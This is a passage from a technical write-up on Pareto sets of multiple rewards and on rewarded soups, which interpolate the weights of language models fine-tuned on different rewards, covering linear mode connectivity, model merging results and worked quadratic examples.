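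Two rewards normally give a curve, and three give a surface. A smooth curve has no area, so one parameter isn't enough for a PCS with three rewards. A long curve could wind back and forth across the surface, but to pass within a distance ε of every point on a surface of area A, it would need a length of about A/(2ε). Interpolating between three endpoints is more natural because it leaves two free coefficients, which matches the surface's two dimensions.

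The exceptions are problems with redundant rewards. Hamada and Ichiki (2019), in *Simpliciality of strongly convex problems*, give an example with three rewards, two of them identical, whose Pareto set is a line segment. If three rewards are nearly identical, their front may also be so thin that a curve covers it with a small ε.

### Strongly concave rewards

The clearest positive result is for strongly concave rewards, which curve downwards in every direction at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. For a twice-differentiable reward, this means every eigenvalue of its Hessian is below some fixed negative number. Such a reward has exactly one maximum, and so does any weighted sum of such rewards. Each preference vector μ therefore has a single best solution, θ*(μ).

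Hamada, Hayano and colleagues (2019), in *Topology of Pareto sets of strongly convex problems*, prove that θ*(μ) changes smoothly with μ and reaches every Pareto-optimal solution. (They minimise losses, so their functions are convex.) They also show that if the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the m rewards has rank m − 1 at every Pareto-optimal solution, different preferences give different solutions and the Pareto set has the shape of a simplex. This simplex is a curve segment for two rewards, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four, usually with curved sides. Its corners are the optima of the single rewards, and each edge is the Pareto set of the two rewards whose optima are its endpoints.

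The rank condition prevents two different preference vectors from sharing a best solution. Both would have to make the weighted gradients cancel there. When the rank is m − 1, the vectors that do this all lie on one line through the origin, and only one point on that line has entries that sum to 1.

For two rewards, the condition is easy to check. The rank is 1 unless both gradients are zero, which happens only if both rewards have their maximum at the same θ. In that case the rewards don't conflict, and the Pareto set is a single point. So if two strongly concave, twice-differentiable rewards have different optima, their Pareto set is a smooth curve from one optimum to the other. This curve meets the path criterion, so it is a PCS. Hamada and Ichiki extend the theorem to rewards that are differentiable only once, although the curve may then have kinks.

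With three rewards, the condition can fail in less obvious ways. In an example from Hamada and colleagues, rewritten here as rewards, a solution has three weights x, y and z, and

R₁ = −(x² + y² + z²), R₂ = R₁ − (x + y), R₃ = R₁ + (x + y) − y².

The Pareto-optimal solutions form two regions that touch only at the origin, although we might expect a triangle because the three optima don't lie on one line. At the origin, the gradients are (0, 0, 0), (−1, −1, 0) and (1, 1, 0), which have rank 1 instead of 2. The origin is optimal for every preference vector that gives R₂ and R₃ equal importance, so a line of preferences gives only one solution.

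Lovison and Pecci had stated the simplex result for all smooth convex problems, but this example shows that it doesn't hold for all of them. Failures of the rank condition are rare in high dimensions, however. Hamada and colleagues prove that if the number of weights n is at least m and n − 2m + 4 is positive, adding almost any linear term to each reward, however small, restores the condition. A network has far more weights than rewards, so the main obstacle to applying the theorem is the strong concavity requirement rather than the rank condition.

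Some results don't require strong concavity. In *A connectedness result for convex polynomial multi-objective optimization without boundedness*, Vu (2026) proves a result that, stated for rewards, means that if the rewards are concave polynomials and the constraints are convex polynomials, any two weakly Pareto-optimal solutions are joined by a continuous path of such solutions. But weakly Pareto-optimal solutions can be dominated, like the assistant with rewards (10, 1) in the first section, so such a path may fail the criterion.

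### The curve for two quadratic rewards

With quadratic rewards, we can write the curve down exactly. Let

R₁(θ) = −½(θ − θ₁)ᵀQ₁(θ − θ₁) and R₂(θ) = −½(θ − θ₂)ᵀQ₂(θ − θ₂),

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the two optima. The matrices Q₁ and Q₂ are the Hessians with their signs reversed, so they are positive definite and describe how sharply each reward falls in each direction. At the maximum of (1 − t)R₁ + tR₂, the gradient is zero:

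(1 − t)Q₁(θ − θ₁) + tQ₂(θ − θ₂) = 0.

Collecting the terms in θ gives

θ(t) = [(1 − t)Q₁ + tQ₂]⁻¹[(1 − t)Q₁θ₁ + tQ₂θ₂].

Toure, Auger and colleagues (2018), in *On Bi-Objective convex-quadratic problems*, prove that this curve is the whole Pareto set. Here t is the preference μ. Auger, Brockhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator*, prove the corresponding formula for any number of quadratic rewards.

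The formula is an average of the two optima, but with matrices in place of the numbers 1 − λ and λ. If both matrices are diagonal, with entries q₁ᵢ and q₂ᵢ, the i-th weight has moved a fraction

tq₂ᵢ / [(1 − t)q₁ᵢ + tq₂ᵢ]

of the way from its value in θ₁ to its value in θ₂. The curve bends because this fraction can differ between weights. A weight that matters much more to the second reward than to the first moves early, and one that matters more to the first moves late. Only if the ratio q₂ᵢ/q₁ᵢ is the same for every weight that differs between the optima do these weights all move together along a straight line.

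For example, suppose θ₁ = (0, 0), θ₂ = (1, 1), Q₁ = diag(1, 4) and Q₂ = diag(4, 1). At t = 1/2 the curve passes through (0.8, 0.2), so the first weight has moved 80% of the way to its new value and the second only 20%.

When the matrices aren't diagonal, the best compromise can even change a weight on which the two optima agree. Let θ₁ = (0, 0) and θ₂ = (1, 0), let Q₁ be the identity matrix, and let Q₂ have rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). At t = 1/2 the formula gives (0.6, 0.2). The second weight is 0 at both optima but 0.2 here, because R₂ links the two weights and raising the second partly makes up for the first being too low. Averaging the two solutions can't produce this, even with a separate λ for each weight. Schäpermeier and Kerschke (2026) allow for the same effect when they generate test problems in *BONO-Bench*. They draw the optima from a smaller box than the one they search, since a curved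 Pareto set can leave a box that contains both its ends.

A similar description applies to strongly concave rewards that aren't quadratic. Differentiating the condition that the weighted gradients cancel, as Roy and colleagues do, gives the direction of the curve:

dθ/dμ = Q(μ)⁻¹(∇R₂ − ∇R₁),

where Q(μ) is the mixture of the two Hessians at θ*(μ), with its sign reversed. The two gradients point in opposite directions along the curve, so ∇R₂ − ∇R₁ is a positive multiple of ∇R₂. The solution therefore moves uphill on R₂, but multiplying by Q(μ)⁻¹ makes it go further in directions where both rewards are fairly flat. For non-quadratic rewards the Hessians themselves also change along the way, which is another source of bending.

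Since Q(μ) is positive definite, R₂ rises and R₁ falls along the whole curve. Toure and colleagues show that, for quadratics, a small first step away from one objective's optimum barely lowers that objective. R₁ is flat at its maximum, while R₂ is already rising there. In the diagonal example, at t = 0.05, R₁ has fallen by only 0.6% of its range between the two optima, while R₂ has risen by 26% of its range.

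Many other problems have this same curve as their Pareto set. Applying a strictly increasing function to a reward doesn't change which of two solutions has more of that reward, so dominance stays the same. The one-weight example has a simple Pareto set despite the dent in its front because both of its rewards are increasing functions of quadratics. Schäpermeier and Kerschke use such transformations to produce problems with the same Pareto set but fronts that bulge outward, are straight or are dented. Strong concavity is therefore sufficient for a single curve but not necessary.

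### When the curve breaks

Gaps are a more serious problem than dents. For example, suppose there is one weight θ between 0 and 6. As θ increases, R₁ = 6 − θ falls steadily, while R₂ rises to a first peak at θ = 2, dips, and then rises above that peak. R₂ is linear between the values in the table.

| θ | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R₁ | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| R₂ | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

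The solution θ = 2 dominates every θ in (2, 4], since each of these has a lower R₁ and an R₂ that is no higher. The Pareto set therefore has two pieces, [0, 2] and (4, 6]. Every continuous path from θ = 0, the best solution for R₁, to θ = 6, the best for R₂, crosses the dominated interval, so no path can be a PCS.

In this example, the interval from 0 to 6 still contains a PCS, which we get by discarding the dominated stretch. A user could keep a single slider with a dead zone in the middle, but finding the dead zone requires comparing solutions across the whole family.

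Finding both pieces by training can also be hard. At θ = 2, a small step to the right lowers both rewards, and a small step to the left lowers R₂. *GaussianPSL* (2025) describes how this affects methods that train a whole family of solutions by gradient steps. If all the initial solutions are near one piece, training moves them onto that piece and stops without finding the other, even if the other has better trade-offs.

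Gaps like this arise easily when rewards have several peaks. Auger and colleagues study problems in which each reward is, in effect, the highest of several quadratic peaks. They prove that every Pareto-optimal solution lies on the curve of some pair of peaks, one from each reward. Each reward of a Pareto-optimal θ is set by one peak. If another solution dominated θ on those two peaks alone, its actual rewards would be at least as high as the values those peaks give it, so it would also dominate θ in the full problem, which contradicts θ's optimality. The Pareto set is therefore the undominated part of a collection of curves. In some of Schäpermeier and Kerschke's test problems, each reward has 500 peaks, which gives 250,000 pairs, and the front can switch between different pairs' curves many times.

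A switch doesn't always leave a gap in the front. Suppose we change R₁ in the example so that it falls from 4 to 2 as θ goes from 0 to 2, drops to 1 at θ = 3, returns to 2 at θ = 4 and then falls to 0 at θ = 6. Now θ = 2 and θ = 4 both have rewards (2, 2). The front is an unbroken line from (4, 0) to (0, 4), but the Pareto set is still in two pieces, and any continuous path between them has to pass through dominated solutions.

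### What changes for neural networks

A network's rewards are not strongly concave functions of its weights. One reason is that swapping two neurons in the same hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes θ but not what the network does. A best network therefore has many equally good copies, while a strongly concave reward has only one maximum. Non-concave rewards may also have separate peaks, so the theory doesn't rule out gaps. *PINNverse* (2025), which trains networks to fit differential equations, reports that the fronts of neural networks typically mix convex and concave regions, though such a mix alone doesn't rule out a path.

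There may also be no best network. If a network chooses between answers with probabilities that depend on its final-layer scores, scaling up those scores can keep making the best answer more likely without ever making it certain. The path criterion then has no exact endpoint, though the approximate version can handle this by allowing a small tolerance ε on both rewards. Penalties on large weights, or on moving far from a reference model, usually remove the problem.

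However, the symmetry that breaks the theorem can also make it easier for a path to exist. In the last example, a path had to get from θ = 2 to θ = 4 without lowering the rewards. If the model had other weights that could change while the rewards stayed at (2, 2), the path could use them to go around the dip. This path would satisfy the criterion, which allows a path to stay at one reward vector.

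Spare neurons provide this kind of room. Suppose a network has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, and one of these neurons is inactive, with all its weights at zero. We can gradually transfer an active neuron's function to the inactive one by multiplying all the active neuron's weights by √(1 − s), giving the inactive neuron a copy of the original weights multiplied by √s, and raising s from 0 to 1. Throughout, the two neurons' outputs add up to the original output, and the sum of squared weights stays the same. The first neuron is then free to take over another neuron's function, and repeating this process can produce any reordering of the neurons without changing the network's behaviour.

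*Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and ℓ2-regularization on the loss landscape* (2026) proves a related result for two-layer ReLU networks with a penalty on squared weights. If the network has at least one more neuron than the smallest optimal solution needs, its optimal solutions form a connected set. The theorem concerns a single training loss, so it gives a path between equally good solutions to one problem. A PCS for two rewards would need such connections all along the front, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

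Extra room of this kind can join separate pieces of the Pareto set, but it can't close a gap in the front. That requires new behaviour, because moving between solutions with equal rewards adds no new reward vectors. In a finite Markov decision process with fully randomised policies, the front for two rewards is an unbroken chain of polytope edges. If a network is flexible enough to imitate those policies closely, its front should have only small gaps. A path with a small ε is therefore plausible for large networks, though it may be strongly curved.

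## Interpolating fine-tuned networks: the method and its two assumptions

Rewarded soups use the simplest path between two trained networks, a straight line in weight space. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) proposed them in *Rewarded soups* as a less compute-intensive alternative to reward-weighted retraining. The method relies on two assumptions, which they call working hypotheses because their experiments support them but their proofs cover only simplified cases.

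### The procedure

The method starts with a single pre-trained network, which for language models has also had some supervised training in following instructions. It then takes four steps.

1. Make one copy of the network for each of the N rewards, and fine-tune each copy by reinforcement learning on its own reward alone. The architecture, the learning algorithm and its settings stay the same in all runs. This gives the endpoints θ₁, …, θₙ.
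2. Choose coefficients λ₁, …, λₙ that are non-negative and sum to 1, and average the endpoints weight by weight: λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ. With two rewards, this is (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂.
3. Repeat step 2 for many values of λ, score each averaged network on validation data (examples kept out of training) by whatever the user cares about, and keep the best.
4. Deploy that one network, which costs no more to run than an endpoint.

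Rame and colleagues trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to summarise news, with one reward for completeness and one for faithfulness to the source. For a story about vigilante mobs in Malawi, the summary from the completeness endpoint included the suspected vampires, the killings and the no-go zones declared by the UN and the US embassy. As λ rose, the summaries lost these details a few at a time. The summary from the faithfulness endpoint included only that the violence had caused panic and death.

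The user's preferences are used only at step 3, after all the training. If preference weights vary in steps of 0.1, reward-weighted retraining needs 11 runs for two rewards, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. A rewarded soup needs one run per reward, and adding another reward later takes one more run.

The method saves less compute than one would expect from these counts. A developer can choose the preference vectors more efficiently than with an even grid, as in SURF, and the search over λ in step 3 grows just as fast with the number of rewards. But each candidate in that search needs only an evaluation, which usually takes far less compute than a training run.

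### The two hypotheses

Rame and colleagues state their hypotheses for any number of rewards:

- Linear mode connectivity (LMC): for all coefficients λ and every reward Rₖ, Rₖ(λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ) ≥ λ₁Rₖ(θ₁) + … + λₙRₖ(θₙ).
- Pareto optimality: the set of all the interpolated networks is a PCS for the N rewards.

So LMC means that averaging the weights does at least as well, on every reward, as picking an endpoint at random with probabilities λ.

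Linear mode connectivity (LMC) originally referred to a single measure of performance. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite et al., 2019) compares the highest error rate on the line between two networks with the mean error rate of the two, and counts them as connected if the difference is below two percentage points. The paper's networks all learned the same task and had similar error rates, so the test requires the error rate to stay roughly flat along the line. Networks trained on different rewards score very differently on each reward, and LMC then compares the interpolated network's reward with a sloping straight line between the endpoints' rewards.

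For several tasks, Rame and colleagues treat LMC as confirmed because the curve of interpolated reward vectors lies above the straight line between the endpoints' vectors. Lying above the line is a weaker property than LMC, because the plot doesn't show which λ produced which vector. Suppose the endpoints have rewards (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the network at λ = 1/2 has (0.9, 0.4). Its vector lies well above the line, but LMC fails because it requires a second reward of at least 0.5. This may not matter to a user who can search over λ. A direct check plots each reward against λ, as Rame and colleagues do for image captioning.

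By the path criterion of the previous section, the Pareto optimality assumption holds for two rewards if the endpoints have the highest R₁ and R₂ of all available networks and no available network dominates an interpolated one. "Available" means attainable by fine-tuning with the same procedure, since better data or a better algorithm could always produce a better network. The true front is unknown even for these networks, so Rame and colleagues compare their soups with reward-weighted retraining. That comparison can't show what happens where the front has a dent, because retraining doesn't find the trade-offs there either.

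### Lemma 1

Pareto optimality gives users a guarantee, which Rame and colleagues call Lemma 1. If the interpolated family is a PCS and the user wants to maximise a weighted sum, R̂ = μ₁R₁ + … + μₙRₙ, then for some λ the interpolated network is optimal for R̂.

To prove it, let θ maximise R̂ among all available networks. If every μᵢ is positive, θ is Pareto-optimal, by the earlier argument about weighted sums, so its reward vector is on the front. By the definition of a PCS, some interpolated network has the same reward vector, and so the same R̂.

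Rame and colleagues also allow preferences of zero. Their proof has a small gap in that case, because a network that dominates θ may only tie with it on R̂. We can close the gap by choosing θ to have the highest unweighted sum of rewards among the networks that maximise R̂, assuming such a network exists. Any network that dominated θ would also maximise R̂ and would have a higher unweighted sum, which contradicts the choice of θ.

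The lemma guarantees only that a suitable λ exists. In the captioning experiment, setting λ equal to μ worked nearly as well as searching for λ, but the proof gives no reason to prefer that choice.

Rame and colleagues acknowledge that the lemma covers only users whose utility is a weighted sum, and that such utilities can't express every human preference. Their hypothesis covers more users than the lemma does, since a true PCS serves anyone whose utility increases with the average rewards. A harder limit to overcome is that the rewards may leave out something the user wants. If the endpoints were fine-tuned for completeness and faithfulness, and a user also wants funny summaries, that user's utility depends on more than those two rewards. The best network for this user may then be far from the interpolated family.

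### Neither hypothesis implies the other

LMC always holds for concave rewards, because a concave function's value at an average of points is at least the average of its values at those points (Jensen's inequality). Pareto optimality can still fail. For the earlier pair of quadratic rewards, the Pareto set bends through (0.8, 0.2), which gives higher values of both rewards than the midpoint of the straight line.

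The exponential example with one weight shows the reverse. Its interpolated family is the whole Pareto set, but choosing between the endpoints by a fair coin toss gives a higher expected value of both rewards than using the midpoint.

Behind this example is a general difference between the hypotheses. A strictly increasing transformation of a reward can't affect whether a family is a PCS, but it does change the chord, and with it the answer to whether LMC holds. For instance, suppose one reward measures how well a language model predicts some text. The endpoints have average losses of 1 and 3, and the network halfway between them has 2.1. If the reward is minus the loss, LMC fails, because −2.1 is below the chord's −2. Many researchers report perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the average loss. The endpoints' perplexities are 2.7 and 20.1, which average 11.4, and the midpoint's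 is 8.2. With minus the perplexity as the reward, the same three networks satisfy LMC easily. (The transformation has to apply to the average. Transforming the score of each answer before averaging can change which network dominates which.)

By itself, LMC guarantees only rough coverage. Consider two rewards, each scaled to be 1 at its own endpoint and 0 at the other, where each endpoint is the best available network for its own reward. Every vector on the front then lies between 0 and 1 on both rewards. LMC puts the midpoint network at 0.5 or more on both, so the interpolated family ε-covers the front with ε = 0.5. It may do no better. If the interpolated rewards follow the chord exactly and some other network scores nearly 1 on both rewards, every interpolated network falls short of it by nearly 0.5 or more on at least one reward.

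### Why averaging weights works at all

Averaging the weights of two good networks can produce a useless one. Suppose a network has one input x and two ReLU neurons. One neuron computes ReLU(x) and feeds into the output with weight 1, and the other computes ReLU(−x) and feeds in with weight −1, so the output is x. If we swap the two neurons, the output is still x. But if we average the original network with the swapped one, every weight is zero, so the output is zero for every x.

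Networks fine-tuned from a common start are less likely to have this problem, because they usually stay close together in weight space. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, trained pairs of image classifiers on clip art. Two that started from the same pre-trained network ended up 178 apart, compared with 822 for two trained from scratch. The paper found no drop in performance on the line between fine-tuned networks, but clear drops between networks trained from scratch. Distance is probably not the whole explanation, because on chest X-rays the fine-tuned pair was 200 apart and the pair trained from scratch only 255.

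When the endpoints are close, a first-order expansion shows what averaging does. Let f(x, θ) be the network's output for input x, let θ_λ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂, and let g be the gradient of f with respect to the weights at θ_λ. Then

f(x, θ₁) ≈ f(x, θ_λ) + λ g·(θ₁ − θ₂),

f(x, θ₂) ≈ f(x, θ_λ) − (1 − λ) g·(θ₁ − θ₂).

Multiplying the first line by 1 − λ and the second by λ, and adding, makes the gradient terms cancel:

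(1 − λ)f(x, θ₁) + λf(x, θ₂) ≈ f(x, θ_λ).

The interpolated network's output differs from the weighted average of the endpoints' outputs by at most ½λ(1 − λ)C‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where C bounds the second derivative of f along the line between the endpoints. Halving the distance between the endpoints divides this bound by four.

Ensembling, an old technique, averages the outputs of several networks and often makes fewer errors than any single member. *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022), from which rewarded soups take their name, compared averaging outputs with averaging weights for networks fine-tuned on one task with different settings. Apart from a calibration factor, it approximates the loss of averaged weights minus the loss of averaged outputs as ½λ(1 − λ)(V − L″), where L″ is the second derivative of the loss along the line and V measures how much the endpoints' outputs disagree.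 V is small when the endpoints predict alike or when the averaged network is confident. The approximation tracked the true differences well, except at the highest learning rate, where the endpoints were far from their common start.

This argument explains why the averaged network still works, but it doesn't establish LMC. If θ₁ is at a maximum of R₁, the gradient of R₁ is zero there, so the difference between R₁(θ₁) and R₁(θ₂) is of the order of the squared distance between θ₁ and θ₂. The terms that the expansion ignores can then be as large as that difference. Whether R₁ is above or below the chord depends on how R₁ curves along the line, which a first-order expansion doesn't capture.

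### Where linear mode connectivity fails

Interpolation fails most clearly between networks trained from scratch. Frankle and colleagues took several networks and trained two copies of each from the same random weights, varying only the order of the training images and the random alterations made to them. When they interpolated between the weights of the two trained copies, the error rose to the level of random guessing for every network except the smallest.

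Frankle and colleagues then let the copies share the beginning of training before splitting. Sharing the first 3% was enough to connect copies of a small network on small images (ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10), while a larger one (ResNet-50 on ImageNet) needed 20%. The results were the same when they gave two of the smaller networks a full training run after the split, so having less time to drift apart doesn't explain the connection. The endpoints of a rewarded soup share all of pre-training, which makes connectivity plausible. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) makes the same point about language models in general, but adds that shared pre-training doesn't guarantee safe merging for arbitrary fine-tuned networks.

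Endpoints can also move too far during fine-tuning. Wortsman and colleagues saw barriers mainly between networks fine-tuned with high learning rates. Rame and colleagues doubled the number of fine-tuning steps on two tasks and still got good fronts, so long training isn't necessarily a problem. But they expect fully antagonistic rewards to cause trouble by pulling the endpoints further apart.

The most worrying cases are networks that start from the same pre-trained weights and are fine-tuned on the same task but are still not linearly connected. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) studied text classifiers fine-tuned from one BERT model in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*. On each of three tasks, the runs differed only in their random seed, yet some pairs had large barriers. They define the barrier as the largest amount by which the loss on the line between two networks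 exceeds the linear interpolation of the two networks' losses, so a barrier of zero is exactly LMC with minus the loss as the only reward.

The classifiers formed clusters, with low barriers within each cluster and high barriers between them. When the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, classifiers in one cluster relied mostly on shared words, so they tended to accept "the cat chased the dog" as following from "the dog chased the cat". Those in the other cluster used syntax. Further training didn't generally bring the clusters together, and networks near the centre of a cluster became more firmly part of it.

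If different seeds can lead to different strategies, different rewards presumably can too. The comparison isn't fully direct, though, because the seed also set the initial weights of each classifier's final layer, whereas the endpoints of a rewarded soup normally share all their initial weights.

Juneja and colleagues also point out that low loss between each pair of networks doesn't guarantee low loss when all of them are interpolated together. Three networks can have low loss along all three sides of their triangle and higher loss in the middle, so with three or more rewards, checking LMC for each pair of endpoints is not enough.

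### What recent theory adds

Research on merging fine-tuned models often uses task vectors, which are the differences between the fine-tuned weights and the common starting weights. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (2025) proves that after one epoch of plain gradient descent a task vector is just the negative gradient of the loss, times the step size. For rewards, this gives a direct link between interpolation and retraining. After one step of size η from the start θ₀, the endpoint for reward Rᵢ is θ₀ + η∇Rᵢ(θ₀). Averaging the endpoints with coefficients λ gives

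θ₀ + η[λ₁∇R₁(θ₀) + … + λₙ∇Rₙ(θ₀)],

which is exactly one step of reward-weighted retraining with μ = λ.

From the second step on, the two methods differ, because each endpoint computes its gradient at its own position. With two rewards, the difference after two steps is

μ(1 − μ)η²(H₁ − H₂)(g₁ − g₂),

plus terms of order η³, where gᵢ and Hᵢ are the gradient and Hessian of Rᵢ at θ₀. It vanishes if the Hessians are equal. The calculation is for plain gradient steps, and the reinforcement learning used for language models takes noisier and more complicated ones.

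The paper concludes that merging briefly fine-tuned models can work as well as merging fully fine-tuned ones, or better. This is less useful for building a PCS, because a briefly fine-tuned endpoint has gained little of the reward it was trained on. The interpolated models may perform well for their place between the endpoints, yet the family may still miss both ends of the Pareto front.

*A Unified Generalization Framework for Model Merging* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) derives a related trade-off for models fine-tuned on different tasks. In its bounds, more steps or a higher learning rate reduce the merged model's error on the training data but increase the gap between its performance on training data and on new data. The bounds therefore predict that merged performance first rises and then falls as fine-tuning continues, and the paper reports this pattern in image classifiers. Rame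 and colleagues saw no such decline when they doubled training, perhaps because a penalty kept their language models close to the model they started from.

Even when LMC holds, a merged network can't imitate all its endpoints. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) bounds how closely it can match their hidden states, the internal activations that an input produces. If the hidden states of two networks are a root-mean-square distance Δ apart, no merged network's hidden states can be closer than Δ/2 to both.

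They also merged groups of eight language models, each fine-tuned on a different task. For a model with 14 billion parameters, plain averaging lowered accuracy from 97.1% to 95.1% on a sentiment task and from 84.5% to 12.7% on a task about resolving pronouns. Four other merging methods did about as badly on the pronoun task. When they merged pairs of models, the distance between hidden states significantly predicted the losses for four of the five methods, but common measures of conflict between task vectors, such as how often their signs disagree, did not.

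These results don't directly refute LMC, because Cao and colleagues compare each merged model with the specialist for the task, while the comparison in LMC is with the average over all the endpoints. Any compromise involves some loss relative to the specialist, but 12.7% on a question with two possible answers is hard to describe as a compromise, because it is far below random guessing.

Whether merging looks successful can also depend on the prompts. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, added pairs of task vectors to a language model and compared the resulting next-word probabilities with a prediction that assumed the two vectors did not interact. They measured the interaction as a percentage of the model's total change. On code prompts, the interaction was 6.0 percentage points larger for the code and safety pair than for the code and mathematics pair, but on mathematics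 prompts the difference was only 0.1 points.

The format of the prompt mattered as much as its content. On a set of public code prompts, the two pairs differed by 6.9 points. When Zhu and colleagues put the same prompts into the template used in fine-tuning, the difference fell to 0.3 points. In a chat template that the fine-tuning hadn't used, it was 12.5. Interaction isn't always harmful, and their tests of whether the generated code ran correctly didn't reliably show the same difference. But every reward in the LMC inequality is an average over a set of prompts, so a developer who tests a soup only in the training template could miss interference that appears when users write prompts in their own way.

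## When the straight line between two optima is Pareto-optimal

Pareto optimality is harder to check than linear mode connectivity (LMC) because an interpolated network must be compared with every other network that training could have produced, not just with its endpoints. For two quadratic rewards, however, there is an exact test that needs only the two optima and the curvature of each reward. Rame and colleagues use the same quadratic model to justify their Pareto optimality hypothesis. They consider it realistic because fine-tuned weights stay close together, and any smooth reward is nearly quadratic in a small enough region.

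### The condition

Take the two quadratic rewards from earlier, with different optima θ₁ and θ₂ and positive definite curvature matrices Q₁ and Q₂ (the Hessians with their signs reversed). Let d = θ₂ − θ₁. The interpolated weights are θ₁ + λd, and the gradients there are

∇R₁ = −λQ₁d and ∇R₂ = (1 − λ)Q₂d.

Since both rewards are strictly concave, a solution is Pareto-optimal exactly when some preference μ makes the weighted gradients cancel. For λ strictly between 0 and 1, neither gradient is zero, so they can cancel only if they point in opposite directions. This happens exactly when

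Q₁d = cQ₂d for some positive number c.

The condition doesn't depend on λ, because moving along the segment changes the lengths of the two gradients but not their directions. So the interior points of the segment are either all Pareto-optimal or all not. The two ends are always Pareto-optimal, because each is the unique maximum of its own reward.

When the condition holds, the segment is the whole Pareto set. For each weight μ, the weighted gradients cancel at the point on the segment where λ = μ/[μ + c(1 − μ)]. This point is the only maximum of the weighted sum, because the sum is strictly concave. As μ goes from 0 to 1, so does λ, so the maxima cover the whole segment.

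With two weights, we can also see this in a contour plot. The contours of each reward are ellipses around its optimum. Where two contours cross, both rewards are higher in a region right next to the crossing, so the crossing point is dominated. At a Pareto-optimal point between the optima, the contours touch without crossing. The condition on d makes them touch this way at every point of the segment.

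### Which rewards satisfy it

If the two Hessians are proportional, the condition holds for every d, and Toure and colleagues prove that the Pareto set is then the segment between the optima. *Challenges of Convex Quadratic Bi-objective Benchmark Problems* (Glasmachers, 2018) shows that the Hessians don't have to be proportional. The segment is also the Pareto set whenever d is a generalised eigenvector of the two matrices, meaning that Q₁d = cQ₂d, even if the matrices differ in other directions.

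Any two such matrices with n rows have n independent directions of this kind. If both matrices are diagonal, the condition reduces to the earlier one, which requires the same ratio of curvatures for every weight that differs between the optima. It therefore always holds when the optima differ in just one weight.

A straight Pareto set is therefore possible for any pair of Hessians, but unless the Hessians are proportional, a randomly chosen d has zero probability of satisfying the condition. Glasmachers had to build the condition into test problems with straight Pareto sets, for instance by choosing the matrices first and then placing the optima along a generalised eigenvector. Fine-tuning includes no such step, so for real networks, how far the segment is from being Pareto-optimal matters more than whether it is exactly Pareto-optimal.

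The test also works for strictly increasing functions of quadratic rewards, because such transformations leave the Pareto set unchanged. We don't need to know the transformation if its derivative at the maximum is positive. It then multiplies the Hessian there by that derivative, which doesn't change the direction of Q₁d or Q₂d, so we can use the Hessian of each transformed reward, measured at its own optimum.

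As before, only the shape of the front changes. If each reward is minus the squared distance from its optimum, the front curves outward. If each is minus the distance, the front is straight. If each is minus the square root of the distance, the front curves inward, so maximising a weighted sum finds only its two ends. The formula for λ above doesn't carry over, since it comes from maximising a weighted sum of the original rewards.

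With more than two rewards, Auger and colleagues show that if all the Hessians are proportional, the Pareto set is the convex hull of the optima, meaning all their weighted averages. For three optima this is normally a triangle, and for four a tetrahedron. Rame and colleagues prove a special case as their Lemma 2, in which each reward is

Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ‖θ − θᵢ‖².

Setting the gradient of the weighted sum to zero gives θ = Σμᵢηᵢθᵢ / Σμᵢηᵢ. The best interpolation coefficients λᵢ are therefore proportional to μᵢηᵢ, so a reward with a sharper peak gets a larger coefficient than it would from its preference alone.

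Biologists use the same geometry to study evolution. According to *The geometry of the Pareto front in biological phenotype space*, if an organism's performance at each task falls with distance from that task's ideal set of traits, and distance is measured the same way for every task, then the best compromises between tasks fill a line segment, triangle or tetrahedron with the ideals at its corners. The result generalises older theorems from location theory, the study of where best to place facilities.

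Checking pairs of rewards isn't enough to establish a flat triangle. Suppose three rewards have their optima at (0, 0, 0), (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the matrices, written row by row, are

Q₁ = [1, 0, 0; 0, 4, 0; 0, 0, 1],

Q₂ = [1, 0, 0; 0, 1, ½; 0, ½, 1],

Q₃ = [1, 0, −½; 0, 1, 0; −½, 0, 1].

Each pair passes the test, so all three edges of the triangle are Pareto-optimal, but no point inside it is. The third weight is 0 at all three optima and therefore throughout the triangle, whereas the best solution for equal preferences has a third weight of about 0.03. The deviation is small, but it shows that even with quadratic rewards, soups can be Pareto-optimal for every pair of rewards without being Pareto-optimal for all three.

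### A worked example

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, give an example with two weights, x and y, to motivate training the endpoints on mixtures of rewards. The rewards are

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)² and r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)².

The optima are (1, 1) and (3, −1), so d = (2, −2). The matrices are Q₁ = diag(2, 2) and Q₂ = diag(2, 8), which gives Q₁d = (4, −4) and Q₂d = (4, −16). These two vectors aren't parallel, so no interior point of the segment is Pareto-optimal.

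For instance, the midpoint (2, 0) has rewards of −2 and −5. The solution (1.6, −0.263), which is on the true Pareto curve, has rewards of about −1.96 and −4.13, so it dominates the midpoint.

Suppose a user gives both rewards equal weight, μ = 0.5. The table compares the best solution overall, the best one on the segment, and the one Xie and colleagues get by setting λ = μ.

| Solution | (x, y) | r₁ | r₂ | Weighted sum |
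|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall | (2, −0.6) | −3.560 | −1.640 | −2.600 |
| Best interpolation, λ = 5/7 | (2.429, −0.429) | −4.082 | −1.633 | −2.857 |
| Interpolation with λ = μ | (2, 0) | −2.000 | −5.000 | −3.500 |

Both rewards have the same curvature in x, so the best compromise moves x halfway from the first optimum to the second. In y, the second reward has four times the curvature of the first, so the best compromise moves y 80% of the way. Interpolation has to move both weights by the same fraction. The best single fraction is 5/7, or about 71%, which is too far for x and not far enough for y.

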